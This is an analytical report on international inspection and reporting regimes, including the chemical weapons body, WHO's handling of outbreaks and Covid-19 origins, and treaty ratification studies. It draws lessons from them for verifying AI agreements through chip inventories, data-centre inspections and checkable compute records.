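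Syria's refusal is weak evidence that the power to assign blame drove it away, because Syria had joined the treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and OPCW experts had been finding gaps in its declarations since 2014. After rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the OPCW in, and its teams visited sites that Assad's government had never declared. Assad's complaints about political bias had helped to protect a real violation.

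The damage among other members was smaller than Russia predicted. No member left, and inspectors kept visiting chemical plants. Votes against the Western position fell from 24 in June 2018 to 15 in April 2021, although abstentions rose. But members no longer routinely agreed without a vote, and in 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the Executive Council, which left it with less influence over the organisation and less reason to defend it.

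Leaked documents showed that some OPCW staff disagreed with the organisation's conclusions about a 2018 attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Russia cited the documents as proof that Western governments had shaped the report. In October 2020 Russia invited Bustani to address the Security Council about Douma, but Western members voted to keep him out. Bustani was a useful witness for Russia because he had been dismissed 18 years earlier and had a court ruling in his favour.

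The chemical weapons case probably understates the risk for an AI body. Most members had no chemical weapons and did not expect to be accused, so they risked little by supporting the new power. The United States and China would be the most likely subjects of any finding about advanced AI. China opposed the power in 2018 even though nobody was accusing it of a chemical attack. It would have more reason to object if an AI inspectorate's staff could name the government behind an incident, and still more if members could vote to add that power after China had joined.

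## The World Health Organization and the reporting of outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, depends on governments to report their own outbreaks, and its experts can visit only if the government agrees. By contrast, any member of the chemical weapons treaty can demand an inspection of another. An AI body that collected incident reports but could not enter laboratories would be in much the same position as WHO. It could still alarm governments despite its limited powers. China refused further inquiries into Covid-19 as political, and the United States has left WHO, partly citing sovereignty.

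### What governments must report

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. For years they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO had to rely on what governments told it. In 2002 and 2003, China concealed the early spread of SARS, a deadly lung disease, and in 2005 WHO's members agreed on a much broader version of the regulations.

The amended text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) requires a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event that may be an international emergency. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always qualify. For other events, officials ask whether the effects are serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it may spread abroad, and whether other countries may restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two answers are yes, they must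 report the event and then keep sending details such as laboratory results and the number of deaths. The duty applies whatever the cause, including a laboratory accident.

The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO runs from the government's assessment of an outbreak rather than from the first case, so a reluctant ministry can delay notification by assessing slowly. Partly for this reason, WHO may also use unofficial sources, such as newspapers or doctors' messages. Before acting on such a report, it must seek what the regulations call "verification" from the government concerned, which has 24 hours to reply.

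If the affected government refuses help and the danger is great enough, WHO should tell other governments what it knows. Before the 2024 amendments, this was optional. The director-general can also declare an international emergency without the affected government's consent. But WHO cannot send in a team uninvited, seize a document or fine anyone.

Unofficial sources mattered in December 2019, when WHO's Beijing office found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese government about it on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January. The first full genome of the virus became public on 11 January, although sequences may have existed in December, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), a report by its scientific advisers. On 12 January, Shanghai authorities closed the laboratory that had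 released the genome, for "rectification". Police in Wuhan had already reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. An international body is least likely to receive unofficial reports from places where officials punish people for making them.

### What early reporting costs

In November 2021 scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of Covid-19 and announced it within days. Britain, the United States and the European Union quickly restricted travel from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry said this amounted to punishing the country for being good at detecting variants. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken before the announcement, so the variant had already reached Europe.

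The regulations give little protection to a country whose travellers or goods are turned away. The government imposing the restrictions must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its scientific reasons. WHO can ask that government to reconsider, but there is no penalty for ignoring the request. The affected country can ask for talks, but arbitration requires both sides' consent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting an outbreak at once would cost a country 10 units in lost trade and tourism. If it stays silent, there is a 30 per cent chance that the outbreak becomes known anyway, and harsher restrictions and blame then cost it 25. Silence therefore costs 7.5 on average, so the government will not report. If foreign doctors and journalists raise the chance of exposure to 50 per cent, silence costs 12.5 on average and reporting becomes the better choice. Compensation that brought the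 cost of reporting below 7.5 would also make reporting the better choice, even without outside sources.

It is hard to measure how often governments make this calculation, because the outbreaks they conceal go unrecorded. South Africa continued to publish its findings about new variants in 2022. Indonesia is a clearer case of a government that stopped cooperating because of the cost. In early 2007 it withheld bird flu samples from WHO after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not afford. Its health minister later suggested, without offering proof, that the United States might use such samples to make biological weapons. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a scheme in which companies that use influenza samples provide vaccines, money or other benefits in return. These terms suggest that the price of vaccines mattered more than the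 alleged weapons.

The US-China AI incident channel would face the same problem if a government expected its warning to lead to new export controls or lost customers. An AI body would also have fewer unofficial sources, because a model that misbehaves inside a company's laboratory may leave no trace outside it, whereas patients with a new disease turn up in foreign hospitals.

### The joint mission to Wuhan

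In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic. In May WHO's members asked the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to help identify the animal source of the virus and its route to humans. The same week, China imposed duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. China said that Australia had been selling barley too cheaply, and it had begun investigating this in 2018, so the duties may not have been a punishment for Australia's call for an inquiry. But other governments could see that asking for an investigation might also harm a country's trade.

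China and WHO negotiated the terms for the study. In a draft dated July 2020, WHO (2020) promised not to exclude any hypothesis. The first phase consisted of studies in Wuhan, including reviews of hospital records, tests on stored blood, and a map of what traders had sold at the Huanan market, where many early patients had worked or shopped. The second phase would depend on the results and might take place elsewhere in China, in neighbouring countries or further away. The draft mentioned laboratory workers as one group whose blood might be worth testing, but it did not include an examination of any laboratory.

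China and WHO also had to agree on the team's final membership. The international experts came from ten countries and worked with an equal number of Chinese experts. The United States proposed three government scientists, but WHO chose none of them. The only American on the team was Peter Daszak, whose organisation had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. His experience was relevant, but he had an obvious interest in clearing the institute. China's say over the team resembled the right of states to reject IAEA inspectors, except that Chinese experts also helped to write the findings.

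The joint study ran from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The foreign experts asked for anonymous, case-by-case records of the 174 earliest known patients, but Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said they received only a summary. According to the advisers' report, about a third of the early patients whose histories were known had links to the Huanan market, and 45 per cent had no link to any market. The foreign experts needed the individual records to correct these figures, because doctors had sometimes used a link to Huanan to decide who counted as a suspected case, which would make that market look more important than it was.

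The joint report, published in March 2021, called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". On the day it came out, Tedros said the team had not examined this possibility thoroughly enough and had struggled to obtain raw data. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign experts, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterpart had agreed to mention the laboratory theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. If his account is right, requiring consensus gave the host a veto over the conclusions as well as access.

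### China's refusal of a second phase

In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China rejected the plan within a week. Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of health, said it showed disrespect for common sense and arrogance towards science, because the joint study had already found a laboratory leak extremely unlikely. Chinese members of the team had told reporters in April that the two sides agreed on methods, findings and next steps, according to the National Health Commission's *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021). Chinese officials also cited patients' privacy, accused other governments of political manipulation, and said the search should move to other countries. China again insisted on following science in an official chronicle, according to China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened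 Global Study of Origins* (2021).

Critics had good answers to most of this. The foreign experts had not audited a laboratory, so they had little basis for ruling one out as the source. Investigators also routinely work with records that have no names, which would have solved the privacy problem. The 2020 terms had provided for further studies in China, though Beijing could fairly reply that it had never agreed to laboratory audits.

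The complaint about politics was stronger. In May 2021 President Biden had given American intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the origin of the virus, and in June Donald Trump had said that China should pay 10 trillion dollars in damages. Tedros announced his plan while the agencies were still at work, and Beijing could reasonably expect its rivals to use anything the auditors found against it. In August China's ambassador in Geneva asked WHO to investigate Fort Detrick, an American army laboratory. No good evidence connected the laboratory with the pandemic, but the request was a reminder to Washington that it would not want foreign inspectors in its own germ laboratories.

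China's refusal is weak evidence of a laboratory leak, because China also withheld data that could have supported an animal origin. A government that expects blame for either explanation has reason to obstruct the study of both. In early 2023 Chinese scientists uploaded genetic sequences from swabs of the Huanan market to an international database. Foreign researchers found raccoon dog DNA in some of the samples that contained the virus, and the sequences then disappeared from public view. Tedros said China should have shared them three years earlier.

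### The advisory group

In 2021 Tedros set up a permanent group of 27 scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, to take over the study of COVID-19's origins. WHO chose the members, who served in a personal capacity, so China no longer had to approve the team. But the group still needed Beijing's consent to obtain Chinese records.

The group met 52 times and reported in June 2025 that most of the available scientific evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident without more information. The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions at its laboratories, but China had provided none of these (WHO, 2025). China had still cooperated in some ways. Its institutes gave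 presentations to the group, and its scientists tested 43,850 stored blood samples from Wuhan and reported no sign of earlier infections.

WHO also asked Germany and the United States for data, including the evidence behind government reports on the origin of the virus, but neither they nor China had provided everything it needed. The CIA had said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. Two months later, German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had privately put the probability at 80 to 95 per cent in 2020. The advisers complained that governments often published such views without the data behind them. Protecting sources might justify this secrecy, as Carnegie and Carson's theory predicts, but without the data WHO could not test the accusation and China could dismiss it.

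Appointing members in a personal capacity did not keep politics out of the group either. The Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a Brazilian member resigned two weeks before publication. WHO gave no reasons in its list of authors. The remaining 23 repeated in Nature's *COVID's origins* that the origin could not be known for certain until governments provided the requested information. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) reported wide criticism that the group had found little new, much of it blaming the missing Chinese data. Choosing more independent experts improved the analysis of the evidence but did not produce the records that the first mission lacked.

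### American objections to the amended regulations

In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad set of amendments to the regulations. One would have required WHO to share information about a serious outbreak if the affected government did not accept help within 48 hours. This would have been useful against a government that behaved as China had. Members did not accept the deadline, but in June 2024 they adopted milder changes. In July 2025, under a different president, the United States rejected those changes.

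HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a statement from the American health department, claimed that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. The same day, HHS published a joint statement by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, that gave further reasons for the rejection. Some of their objections were accurate, but the most alarming one was inaccurate.

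| American objection | What the amended regulations provide |
|---|---|
| WHO could order lockdowns and travel bans | WHO's recommendations are "non-binding advice" |
| Countries would have to adopt digital health documents | Documents may be digital or non-digital |
| WHO would have a larger role in declaring pandemics | Correct: the director-general can declare a "pandemic emergency", but can still only recommend measures |
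| WHO would promote "equitable access" to medical products | Correct: governments must help, subject to their own laws and resources |
| Governments might stifle scientific debate | Partly supported: an annex requires them to be able to address "misinformation and disinformation" |
| China could still influence WHO during an outbreak | Plausible: WHO still needs the host's consent to investigate on site |

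The fear of binding orders came from early in the negotiations, when some governments proposed deleting the word "non-binding" and having states promise to follow WHO's recommendations. Negotiators dropped both ideas, but the statements of 2025 described WHO's powers as if both were in the final text.

The procedure for adopting amendments also gave critics grounds to object, because an amendment binds every government that doesn't opt out within ten months of being notified. Washington opted out one day before the deadline. An AI treaty with this rule would let China opt out if a majority voted to add a power to assign blame, but a state that expected to be blamed could opt out too.

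Washington's complaints about sovereignty and about Chinese influence also required opposite remedies. To resist that influence, WHO would need stronger powers to investigate an outbreak without the host country's approval, and those powers would apply in the United States too.

Members of Congress made similar charges against the pandemic agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in May 2025. Senator Ron Johnson said WHO wanted to declare emergencies that could bring school closures and vaccine mandates. The agreement explicitly denies WHO any authority to impose lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans. It cannot open for signature until members adopt an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that result. The annex is meant to give countries vaccines and other products in return for samples, which would offset some of what they lose by reporting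 outbreaks early.

### The American withdrawal

President Trump ordered the withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the United States declared it complete on 22 January 2026. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cited WHO's handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from the political influence of member states as the reasons. Trump had first tried to leave in 2020, so the 2024 amendments cannot have been the original reason.

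The United States had been paying the WHO about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to HHS. The US government ended this funding and recalled the American staff and contractors working there. An AI body that relied on engineers lent by governments could lose them just as suddenly, along with their knowledge of its systems.

The two sides disagreed about whether the withdrawal was complete. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave after a year's notice if the country had paid its dues for that year. The United States owed more than $133 million for 2024 and 2025, according to WHO figures reported in *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (Shastri). An American official denied that the country had to pay before leaving. HHS complained that WHO had not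 approved the withdrawal and would not return the American flag from outside its headquarters. WHO (2026) called the decision a danger to the United States and the world, and referred the issues raised by the withdrawal to its Executive Board meeting in February and its Assembly in May.

The charge that WHO had been too close to China had more substance than the charge about lockdowns. In January 2020 Tedros publicly praised China's openness. Recordings that the Associated Press later obtained showed WHO officials complaining privately that China was not giving them enough data. The officials feared losing the access they had. Washington took the praise as a sign of Chinese control, but WHO also had a practical reason for it, because only Beijing could give its experts the records they needed.

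## Statistical studies and surveys

China rejected WHO's proposed laboratory audits and the United States left the organisation, but two cases are too few to show whether intrusive rules usually reduce a treaty's membership. Political scientists have therefore compared how many states join treaties with different clauses. Their largest comparisons cover environmental treaties, whose inspectors are unlikely to learn anything of military value.

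### Treaty clauses and membership

Many scholars assume that demanding treaties attract few members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, using 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They recorded which kinds of clause each text contained and counted its ratifications up to 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. They then used regression to estimate how the number of ratifications changes when a clause is present, controlling for the treaty's other clauses, its subject and the number of years it had been open.

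| Clause | Estimated change in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Money or technical help for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Money or technical help for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| A secretariat of its own | −34% | Yes |
| Use of an existing secretariat | −16% | No |

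Targets seem to deter states from joining treaties, while monitoring does not. But the monitoring estimate is imprecise, and its standard error means the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 22 per cent to a rise of 43 per cent. The researchers also coded each clause only as present or absent, so a treaty that requires an annual report counts the same as one that provides for inspectors. They concede that most monitoring and enforcement clauses in the sample may be little more than nominal. Their example is the Kyoto Protocol's Subsidiary Body for Implementation, a committee in which member governments discuss progress. Few governments would stay out of a treaty because of such a committee.

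The result for targets may matter more for AI, because an inspectorate could hardly work without specific limits, and clauses of that kind reduced membership in these treaties.

Two of the same researchers later appear to reach the opposite conclusion about monitoring. In *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, Spilker and Koubi (2016) followed 160 countries and 220 treaties from 1950 to 2000, recording each year which countries newly ratified each treaty. They classed a treaty as "hard" if it had at least two of three features: quantified targets, monitoring with enforcement, and a dispute procedure. The odds of ratification were almost 24 per cent lower for hard treaties, after allowing for each country's wealth, political system and neighbours' decisions. Ratification is rare in any one year, so the effect builds up slowly.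 If a country has a 1 per cent chance of ratifying a soft treaty each year, its chance of ratifying within twenty years is about 18 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a hard treaty.

This result reveals little about monitoring alone. In the examples that both papers list, Spilker and Koubi counted a treaty's monitoring only if the treaty also had enforcement. The whaling convention has targets and monitoring but no enforcement, so they classed it as soft. All five of their examples of hard treaties have quantified targets, which alone could explain the result. The measure also includes dispute procedures, which were associated with higher membership in the earlier study.

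They found that the odds of ratification were about a third lower in countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority than in countries where the government can ratify alone. The United States is one of the supermajority countries, since a treaty there needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, but it was not solely responsible for the difference. A requirement for an ordinary majority had no clear effect.

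It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. Spilker and Koubi expect strict clauses to matter most where members cannot punish cheating in kind, as with pollution, since nobody would respond to a neighbour's pollution by polluting more. Rivals in AI could respond in kind by restarting the training runs they had agreed to stop, so such clauses might affect membership less. But AI inspections could expose military secrets, which is the main reason states refuse inspectors in Coe and Vaynman's theory. Their theory also implies that monitoring would deter few states from joining environmental treaties, so the environmental results do not count against it.

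### Clauses that never reach the text

A more serious difficulty is that governments write the clauses they later ratify. Negotiators leave out inspections if they expect important states to reject them, so the treaties that include inspections tend to be those where few governments objected to them.

Suppose a treaty on a harmless subject would attract 150 members without inspections and 120 with them, while a treaty on a sensitive subject would attract 100 without them and 40 with them. Negotiators accept losing 30 members but not 60, so they include inspections only in the first treaty. A researcher who compares the two treaties sees 120 members in the one with inspections and 100 in the one without. Inspections therefore appear to attract members, even though they would reduce the membership of either treaty.

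Counts of treaty ratifications leave out failed negotiations. The biological weapons protocol, for example, never opened for ratification, so these counts do not include the American refusal.

Because of this problem, Bernauer and colleagues think they have probably underestimated how much specific obligations, and perhaps monitoring and enforcement, deter states from ratifying. To correct for it, they would have needed, for each clause, a factor that affected whether negotiators included it but did not otherwise affect ratification. They judged it impossible to find one for every clause. But they point out that if treaties contained only what every state would accept, membership would not vary so widely. They also obtained similar results for rich and poor countries, and for democracies and autocracies. These are good arguments against the claim that negotiators foresee every refusal, but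 negotiators who foresee refusals only roughly would still leave inspections out of the most sensitive treaties, and the comparison would still be misleading.

The bias could also run the other way, making monitoring seem to deter states from joining more than it does. Governments may insist on strict monitoring when they distrust one another and cheating is tempting, which is also when many states would stay out anyway. The estimate that aid to developing countries multiplies membership by seven has a similar weakness, because negotiators are most likely to offer aid when they need many poor countries to join. Aid probably does attract members, since its effect was stronger among the poorest countries, but the true effect may be smaller than the estimate.

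Counting ratifications also gives every state the same weight. An AI agreement with 150 members would score well in such a study even if neither the United States nor China had joined.

### Who adopts the Additional Protocol

The IAEA's Additional Protocol avoids part of the selection problem because the agency offers much the same inspection terms to every state without nuclear weapons. Researchers can therefore study which states accept them. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 non-nuclear-armed states had both a safeguards agreement and the protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither.

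Most of those 47 may not have refused anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) described most of the 66 countries then without a protocol as developing countries with few or no declared nuclear activities. Only about half a dozen states with nuclear assets opposed it. A country without a reactor has little to hide from inspectors, and little reason to spend its officials' time on the paperwork. A researcher who counted all 66 as refusing inspection would mostly be measuring which governments lacked staff or interest.

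Political ties seem to matter too. Belfer Center's *The Hegemon's Toolkit* presents work by the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found a statistically significant relationship between a state's affiliation with the American-led order and its commitment to the non-proliferation regime as a whole. Her case studies deal with the protocol itself, which the United States promoted successfully in Japan and Indonesia but not in Egypt, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*.

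Such a pattern has at least two possible explanations. Washington may press and reward its friends until they sign, or its friends may sign because they do not expect anyone to use the inspections against them. Adoption would be evidence of trust only in the second case. Some states also ratify the protocol because others require it in return for peaceful nuclear cooperation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Washington could try something similar by selling advanced chips only to countries that accepted AI inspections. That might bring in dozens of countries, but China would have to believe that Washington would relax its export controls in return.

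Kaplow (2015) uses the agreements a state has joined to estimate what it already wanted. He scored each state for each year based on which of 22 non-proliferation and nuclear security agreements it had joined and which it could have joined. The United States fell from 27th in 1990 to 111th in 2010 because its score hardly moved while other countries' scores rose. A government can therefore press others to accept controls without being very keen to join agreements itself.

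If states join an agreement mainly because they already support its aims, their good behaviour as members is weak evidence that inspections changed anything. Kaplow argues that such support explains most decisions to join, since few governments face outside pressure over, for example, an obscure convention on nuclear waste. His argument fits the Additional Protocol less well, because the United States campaigned for it. Joining does not prove good faith either. By Kaplow's count, 18 states besides the five recognised nuclear powers have sought nuclear weapons since 1940, and nine states have done so while belonging to the non-proliferation treaty.

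### Vetoes, secretariats and staff

Treaty records contain less information about who should run an international body. Bernauer and colleagues expected a treaty with its own secretariat to attract members, since a secretariat can advise small governments and mediate disputes, but such treaties had 34 per cent fewer ratifications than treaties with no secretariat. The researchers suggest this may be because governments create new secretariats for their most ambitious treaties, which would have had fewer members anyway. The difference was also no longer statistically significant when they excluded protocols, leaving the 143 main treaties. The finding is therefore poor evidence against creating a new body for AI.

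They also tested whether states prefer treaties whose highest body decides unanimously, which gives every member a veto, and found no significant effect. Most states have little reason to expect that an environmental treaty's members will vote against their vital interests, but Moscow fought for its veto in 1946 because it expected to be outvoted on such interests. An average across all countries can hide strong preferences in the two whose membership matters most for AI.

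These data also cannot show whether seconded staff reduce trust, because they record whether a secretariat exists but not who employs its staff. They would not distinguish a secretariat of career civil servants from one full of engineers on loan from American laboratories. A proper test would need a record of each official's nationality and employer over many years, and of what governments told the body or let it see. Even that test could be confounded, because bodies tend to borrow experts for technical and urgent work, which may arouse more suspicion whoever does it. The change from UNSCOM to UNMOVIC does not isolate the effect of staffing either, because Iraq admitted the new inspectors under threat of invasion.

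Carnegie and Carson's finding about the IAEA concerns how a body protects its files, not who works there, but a government that distrusts the staff will also doubt that the files are secure.

### Public opinion on military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that Ipsos conducted in January 2026 of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal, in which AI advised people, acted with a human in the loop or acted alone. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries.

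The belief that AI is beneficial was the strongest predictor of support across the six uses, followed by hawkish views about military force. Trust in major powers also mattered in some places. The researchers expected people who distrust those powers to see military AI as a necessity, and Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive. But in Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States were also more supportive. Trust in one's own side may therefore increase support for arming, while trust in a rival may reduce it. A poll question about trust in "major powers" in general would mix these two effects.

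Jungherr and colleagues also expected people who saw greater risks in AI to oppose its military use, but found the opposite. They suggest that some respondents regard military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, warnings about dangerous AI could increase support for either a race or an agreement, depending on whether people think the rival would keep its word. The survey cannot establish this because it shows only that opinions are correlated, not that one causes another. The pattern could also arise if some respondents tend to give high ratings regardless of the question.

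Asking people about military AI is a poor substitute for asking about an inspectorate, because someone who wants autonomous drones may still want inspectors in data centres, just as a supporter of nuclear deterrence could support the New START inspections. Researchers could describe an inspectorate and randomly vary one detail, such as whether its staff are international civil servants or come from a rival's laboratories. This would remove the selection problem in the treaty studies, because clauses would be assigned at random rather than chosen by negotiators worried about refusals. But respondents would judge a short description without knowing which secrets were at stake.

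Polls can predict only so much, because governments know things the public does not. A poll of the American public in 1987 could not have measured what the intelligence agencies feared losing to Soviet inspectors. Public opinion has more influence once a treaty reaches the US Senate, where 34 of the 100 members can block it. Chinese citizens cannot vote out their leaders, and they may be careful about what they tell pollsters, so their answers may partly repeat the official position.

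Polls should be a better guide to fears about sovereignty, because people can have these fears without access to secrets. For example, the false claim that WHO could order lockdowns would worry voters more than it would worry an intelligence agency.

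## Trials of inspection methods that protect secrets

Engineers have tried to find out whether inspectors could do their job without learning secrets, first with nuclear warheads and more recently with AI data centres. Surveys can show what people think of an inspectorate, but they can't answer this question. The warhead trials used real equipment and inspection teams, whereas several of the AI techniques are still only designs.

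### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

Suppose a country promises to dismantle a nuclear bomb and shows inspectors a sealed container that it says holds the bomb. A full radiation measurement would help confirm this, but it could also reveal how the bomb is made, information that the non-proliferation treaty forbids nuclear powers to share. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard, and shows only whether the object passes or fails.

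In 2007, Britain and Norway began designing a way to inspect nuclear material without revealing secrets. It was the first time a country with nuclear weapons and one without had worked together on this problem. Their paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), describes a gamma-ray detector connected to a box of electronics. The box shows a green light if it finds enough of the declared material and a red light if it does not, then deletes the data.

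Britain and Norway held a trial in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, so the Norwegians played a nuclear power that was dismantling a bomb and the British played the inspectors. The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The hosts took away phones and watches, covered sensitive objects, and read the inspectors' notes before letting them leave the secure area. The inspectors sealed containers with glitter set in glue and photographed its random pattern so they would notice if anyone replaced a seal. They used the information barrier four times, and it gave a green light each time.

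Both teams finished highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite some obvious faults. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

A second exercise, in December 2010, went worse. This time the British hosted, at their Atomic Weapons Establishment, with instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how they had made the container. The Norwegian inspectors could not work out whether material might leave by another route or whether the hosts could fake the measurement. They left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process.

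The same two allies reached high confidence in a mock laboratory with a helpful host, but not at a real weapons site with a guarded host. The 2010 exercise was only a familiarisation visit, and later visits might have cleared up some of the confusion. But a rival would probably behave more like the 2010 hosts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an American and British exercise of 2010–11 that also showed how easily participants could lose confidence in the process.

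### Trusting the device

A device that shows only a coloured light protects the host's secrets, but inspectors cannot tell from the light alone whether a result is true or rigged. The inspectors may fear that a device supplied by the host always shows green, while the host may fear that one supplied by the inspectors stores the measurement.

Britain and Norway tried to solve this by designing the device jointly and building it from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module with a spare, and then take the original apart to look for changes. Afterwards they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data, which is the one they would most want to examine. In the 2009 exercise the teams only pretended to authenticate the inspection equipment.

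The engineers later tested the device on real plutonium, at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. By then it could check whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed level. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which would be easier to check. But in 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom still called the device a research tool and said using it in practice would be challenging.

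A green light also cannot prove that the container holds the declared bomb, because it shows only that the right kind of material is present. Britain and Norway call this the "initialization problem" and did not solve it. AI inspectors would face a version of it whenever they tested a model, because they would need to know that it was the model the developer actually used.

Most of these trials took place among friendly states. In 2017, for example, Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States held a joint exercise at a British air base, according to NTI. Rivals can at least do such research together, though, since the United States and Russia worked with the IAEA from 1996 to 2002 on ways to verify secret forms of weapons material. But no arms control treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that a country dismantled a warhead.

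### Counting chips and watching data centres

An AI inspectorate could combine five techniques that aim, like the information barrier, to answer a question about compliance and reveal little else.

| Technique | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | Who must trust whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chip inventory | Number, type and location of chips | What the chips are doing | The inspector must trust that the list is complete | Some checks established, others new |
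| Data-centre inspection | Chip count, power use, cabling | Code, data and weights | The host must trust inspectors to keep to agreed areas | Usable now |
| Sampled re-running of records | Whether the sampled records are true | The contents of the records | Both must trust the machines that repeat the work | Partly tested |
| Verification hardware on network cables | Digital fingerprints of the traffic | The traffic itself | Each side can check the other's equipment | Designed and simulated, not built |
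| Jointly trusted data centre | Results of agreed tests | Weights, code and the content of the tests | Both must trust the building and its machines | Proposed |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes first building an inventory of chips, by registering them as they leave the factory or through declarations that inspectors check, and then monitoring the chips while they are in use. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres because only a few factories make the chips and developers may learn to train one model across many small sites.

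Governments must first agree which chips to include. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers specialised AI chips but not gaming or general-purpose processors. This keeps the list manageable, but Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as the specialised ones.

To check the list, inspectors could tour a data centre by video, a method that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes as relatively established. They could also pick chips at random and ask the owner at short notice to send them back, which an owner who had secretly sold them could not do. The paper classes this second method as novel and fairly invasive. It proposes both methods for enforcing American export controls and suggests that this use would also test them for later treaties. The experience would be useful, but China may find it hard to accept a method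 as neutral if the United States first used it to keep chips away from China.

Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also rates inspection as ready to use. Working out what the machines are doing from external measurements is harder. A power meter shows that a hall full of chips is busy, but a climate simulation can look much like AI training. Ansari found no published estimate of how often inspectors relying on power readings would mistake one for the other. Software that also uses network and chip readings has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

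Inspectors could instead limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to its users, but not the far larger flow of data needed for groups to train a big model together. Inspectors would have to check and monitor the cabling but would not need to see any code. The two researchers think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

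### Records that inspectors can check without reading

A data centre's owner could keep a record of every job its chips perform and give an inspector a hash of each record, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the data. Nobody can practically work out the data from the hash, and any later change to the data would produce a different hash. The inspector then picks some records at random. The owner must produce the originals, and a trusted machine repeats the computation to see whether it gives the same result. Because the owner handed over the hashes before knowing which records the inspector would pick, it cannot change those records afterwards without being detected.

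Random sampling reduces the number of records inspectors need to check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks does not depend on the total number of records.

Repeating a computation is a useful check only if an honest repeat gives the same answer. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can slightly change what a model produces. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work showing that a trained model's answers can be repeated exactly on the same hardware with the same settings. Training is harder to check. In the comments on his working draft, *a system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya suggested starting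 with checks on the use of models and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. One reader argued that each step of training depends on the steps before it, which rules out spot checks that take little computation, and that audits of finished models would give the most ambiguous results.

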